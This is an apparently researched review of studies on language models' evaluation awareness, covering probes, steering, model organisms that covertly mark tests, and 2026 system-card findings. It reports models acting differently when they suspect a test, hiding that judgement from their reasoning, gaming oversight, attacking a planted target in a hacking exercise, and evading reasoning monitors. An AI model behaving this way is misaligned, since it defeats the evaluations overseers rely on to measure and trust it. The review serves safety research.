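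$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\Big)$$

The probe score of a new prompt is how far its activations extend in the direction of $v$. A low score means its activations resemble those for prompts that mention an evaluator.

To test the probe, the researchers took 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something false, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They tested six models with 7 to 49 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families. In every model, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions stayed close to 0.5, so an arbitrary direction doesn't separate the two sets of prompts.

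The result varied widely within each model, however. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that the real conversations looked more like tests than the tests did. In Nemotron, the last token carried a clear signal only in the earliest layers. Activations from Nemotron's middle layers, averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, separated the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.3. This was the reverse of the direction that worked for two other benchmarks, on arithmetic and truthfulness. Activations that indicate "test" for one benchmark and "real use" for another can't be a clean representation of being in a test.

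### The format objection

MASK prompts differ from WildChat conversations in topic, length and style, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. A probe might therefore detect only what benchmarks look like and contain no information about an observer. Devbunova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying a prompt's purpose separately from its format. She trained one probe in the usual way, on exam questions and real users' messages. She trained a second on four kinds of prompt, including real users' questions that another model had rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes classified as tests.

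| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' questions rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of an exam question. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on the probe's output.

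Devbunova concludes from the last column that a probe can find a genuine signal about purpose once format no longer reveals the answer. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An opening line from an everyday dialogue contains hardly any sign that someone is testing the reader, so a perfect score on such lines is suspicious. The probe was trained on other lines from the same benchmark and may have learned to recognise that benchmark's style. Testing it on a benchmark absent from its training data would help settle this.

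The objection applies less to Heidari and colleagues' probe, because the two prompts in each pair differ only in their wording about users and evaluators. But a direction found from matched pairs can still respond to other features of new prompts. If a model associates AI evaluators with exam questions, for example, the same direction could also distinguish exams from chats. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out. A harder test would compare the probe with a meaningful direction, such as one from casual to formal writing.

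Differences in training may also explain a conflict between two earlier results. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that their probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Both of Devbunova's probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues built their probes from prompts that refer to evaluation, whereas Devbunova's were trained on exam questions and dialogue. A probe that responds to exam layouts would be unlikely to flag a plain request for something dangerous.

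### What the same models say

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the six models mentioned being in a test. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored the outputs from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing an answer because of the test. The share of outputs scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17 percent for Nemotron to 6.1 percent for the larger Olmo model. Nearly all of these scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous hint. The 1,024-token limit on outputs may have cut off some later mentions.

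These rates depend on what the judge counts as awareness. Using a scale from 0 to 100 and much looser instructions, GPT-5.4 counted 57 to 67 percent of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models as showing awareness. Most of these outputs discussed an assigned role or instruction, such as the need to stay in character. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. The strict scale therefore seems more accurate, although nobody compared its scores with human ratings.

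A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The strongest rank correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted mentions at least as well as the probe. Heidari and colleagues take this as evidence that what a model represents can differ from what it says.

They may well come apart, but this comparison could hardly have found a strong link. Suppose that a share $p$ of outputs mentions a test. Even if a probe ranked all of these above every other output, its rank correlation with the mentions would be only

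$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is about 0.41 for the larger Olmo model and 0.07 for Nemotron. All the prompts also came from MASK, so the probe had to predict mentions from differences among test prompts. A set that mixed tests with real conversations would have given the probe clearer differences to use.

### Steering towards an evaluator

In four of the models, Heidari and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations while each model answered MASK prompts. Steering towards the evaluator side increased the average awareness score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often produced nothing. Steering towards the user side made little difference, because the scores were already close to zero.

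The direction can therefore influence what a model says about tests, even though it didn't predict which prompts would lead to such remarks. But it was derived from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it might only make a model write about evaluation, much as steering towards food would make it write about food. A belief that someone is testing it should also affect the model's decisions, but the experiment measured only what the model said about evaluation.

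### From base model to reasoning model

In Olmo 3, the probe already worked on the base models. Its performance improved with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed little after that point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later stages, where 1 means identical. Similarity to the base model's direction was only about 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Supervised fine-tuning thus seems to have strengthened and reshaped a distinction the models had already learned in pretraining.

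The share of outputs with any sign of awareness followed a less regular course.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

For the version with 32 billion weights, the table doesn't show the sharp fall after DPO that *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports for responses to harmful requests. The two studies used different prompts and definitions. A harmful request can suggest that somebody is checking the model's boundaries, whereas a MASK prompt mostly gives the model a role to play. The judge of the MASK outputs also had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. For reinforcement learning, Bharadwaj and Kirk also followed Olmo 3.1, which had about three more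 weeks of this training than Olmo 3.

A steady probe result is also compatible with a fall in mentions of tests, because DPO could change what a model writes about tests without changing how well a probe can distinguish tests from conversations using the model's activations.

In the smaller Olmo model, the effect of steering grew with each training stage. In the larger one, it was strongest in the base model, weakened after supervised fine-tuning and recovered somewhat after reinforcement learning. The study's abstract says the effect grew at every stage, but this is true only of the smaller model.

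### Does it increase with model size?

Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) that evaluation awareness grows as a power law with the number of weights. They studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they took the probe from the best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently mistook tests for real use would count as a success.

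They left a fifth family, Qwen, out of the main analysis because of an unusual pattern, which they linked to earlier reports that its training data contained benchmark questions. Qwen's scores, shown in the appendix, didn't rise with model size, so leaving it out weakens the case for a general law. The scores also depended on formatting. GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template, the markup that separates one speaker's turn from the next, than with either of two alternatives.

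In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models, with more sizes per family. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 2 billion weights to 0.66 with 9 billion and 0.59 with 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.79 with 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 with 7 billion and partly recovered in the larger versions. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with one billion weights. When Manek asked that model directly, it gave a usable answer 60 percent of the time, and those answers were about as accurate as guesses.

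Manek also checked whether Qwen showed its unusual pattern because it had memorised the test. The models couldn't complete the test's questions from their opening words, and its text was less predictable to them than similar text, whereas memorisation would have made it more predictable.

The two sets of measurements can both be correct because they cover different models. One study covers Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and the other covers Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Manek's results rule out a single law for all families. They don't show that the leading models of 2026 are worse at recognising tests than smaller ones, since no model in either study has more than 70 billion weights.

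The location of the best layer for Manek's probe also bears on the format objection. It was near the end of the network in the small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but among the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. Manek suggests, cautiously, that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and earlier. A simpler explanation is that early layers have done little processing of the text, so a probe there probably reads surface features. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, in the same Qwen family, probes for whether a statement is true worked best between 64 and 80 percent of the way through the network and were close to guessing at the first layer. If recognising a test required similar understanding, it should not be easiest to detect in the first few layers.

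### Models that mark tests without saying so

There is no record of which prompts an ordinary model took to be tests. Researchers have tried to create one by training models to reveal their judgement through a harmless habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one such attempt, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), in which Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a function takes. The model learned to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model to act as if it were deployed reduced its use of type hints.

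That experiment gives better causal evidence than a change in what a model says about tests, because the steering changed how the model wrote code. But the researchers had planted both the habit and the cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often models develop such habits on their own.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether models with the same habit of using more type hints in tests would keep it when their reasoning didn't mention evaluation. They had each model rewrite parts of its reasoning until no detectable mention remained. A model based on Nemotron still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment, and a smaller one based on Qwen3.5 used them 65 points more often. Reading the chain of thought would have missed this difference, but probes trained on material without any code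 remained predictive on the models' responses to coding tasks, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

Daniel Donnelly and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained the model that adds a section sign to its answers when it believes it is in an evaluation. Further training removed most mentions of tests from its reasoning but kept the sign. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the instructions told the model it was one of the fictional X100 models, with or without a statement about the setting.

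| Prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam benchmark | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, a safety benchmark | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

(The quoted statements are paraphrases.) The exam questions looked the same in every condition, yet the sign almost vanished when the instructions denied that this was an evaluation, so it wasn't a fixed response to exam format. But when the instructions didn't say whether this was an evaluation, the model marked nearly every exam question and very few safety tests. Its unprompted judgements mostly followed the cues that make a text look like an exam.

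Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tried three methods: ten probes, a technique that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. On activations from just before the model began to reason, the best version of each had a median AUROC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four sets of prompts. On one of the sets, none of the three did clearly better than guessing.

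One apparent success was an artefact of format. Every prompt in one benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, before the model had processed the question.

One of the ten probes was built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. Its median AUROC just before the reasoning began was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that a direction can separate test prompts from conversations without indicating which prompts a model takes to be tests. Montoya and colleagues may have got better results because their task was easier. They read activations from the response itself, and all the relevant behaviour in their models involved code.

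### Whether recognition changes decisions

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Bharadwaj and Kirk report that about 3 to 6 percent of responses mentioned a possible evaluation, and that the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher among these responses than among the others.

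Even at the top of both ranges, stated awareness would raise a model's overall refusal rate by only about one point, because 6 percent of 18 points is 1.1. The effect on safety scores could be much larger if many other responses involved unstated awareness. But this kind of comparison can't show that awareness caused the refusals, since an obviously dangerous prompt might lead to both.

Interventions on a model's reasoning or activations address that problem, with mixed results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting it reduced that behaviour. He also reports that suppressing internal features related to fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less often and behave worse. Those features may have other functions, so a belief about tests may not explain the whole change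 in behaviour. Knecht and colleagues (2026, cited in Donnelly and colleagues) inserted and removed statements about evaluation in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates thoughts that a user is testing the model's ability from thoughts that a user is testing its boundaries. When Qwen3-32B answered harmful requests, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after thoughts about ability than after thoughts about boundaries. An average over both kinds could easily show little effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a model that recognises a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

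Models can also react to an observer in opposite ways without mentioning it. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an experiment in which the instructions said that safety researchers were about to review the response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation in the prompts used for this comparison. Information about an observer affected what the models did, but because the instructions included that information, the models didn't have to infer that an observer existed.

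### System cards in 2026

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. They most often publish rates of stated awareness, which can fall even as models get better at recognizing tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

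According to an online article, remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including some in which the model wrote nothing about being tested. Methods for detecting such signs gave weak results on Donnelly and colleagues' model, so the 29 percent is better read as a rough estimate than as a count of the transcripts in which the model believed it was being tested.

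OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming that a model puts into words from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. In a September 9 revision, OpenAI stressed that the measurements cover only what the model writes. This limitation matters more for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, because OpenAI found that the new model had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

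One of the card's alignment tests shows why the limitation matters. Researchers gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This could be a real improvement, or the newer model could have recognised the planted target as part of a test. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

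METR (2026) had raised this problem in June after observing substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, since checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. The uncertainty has grown since then. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
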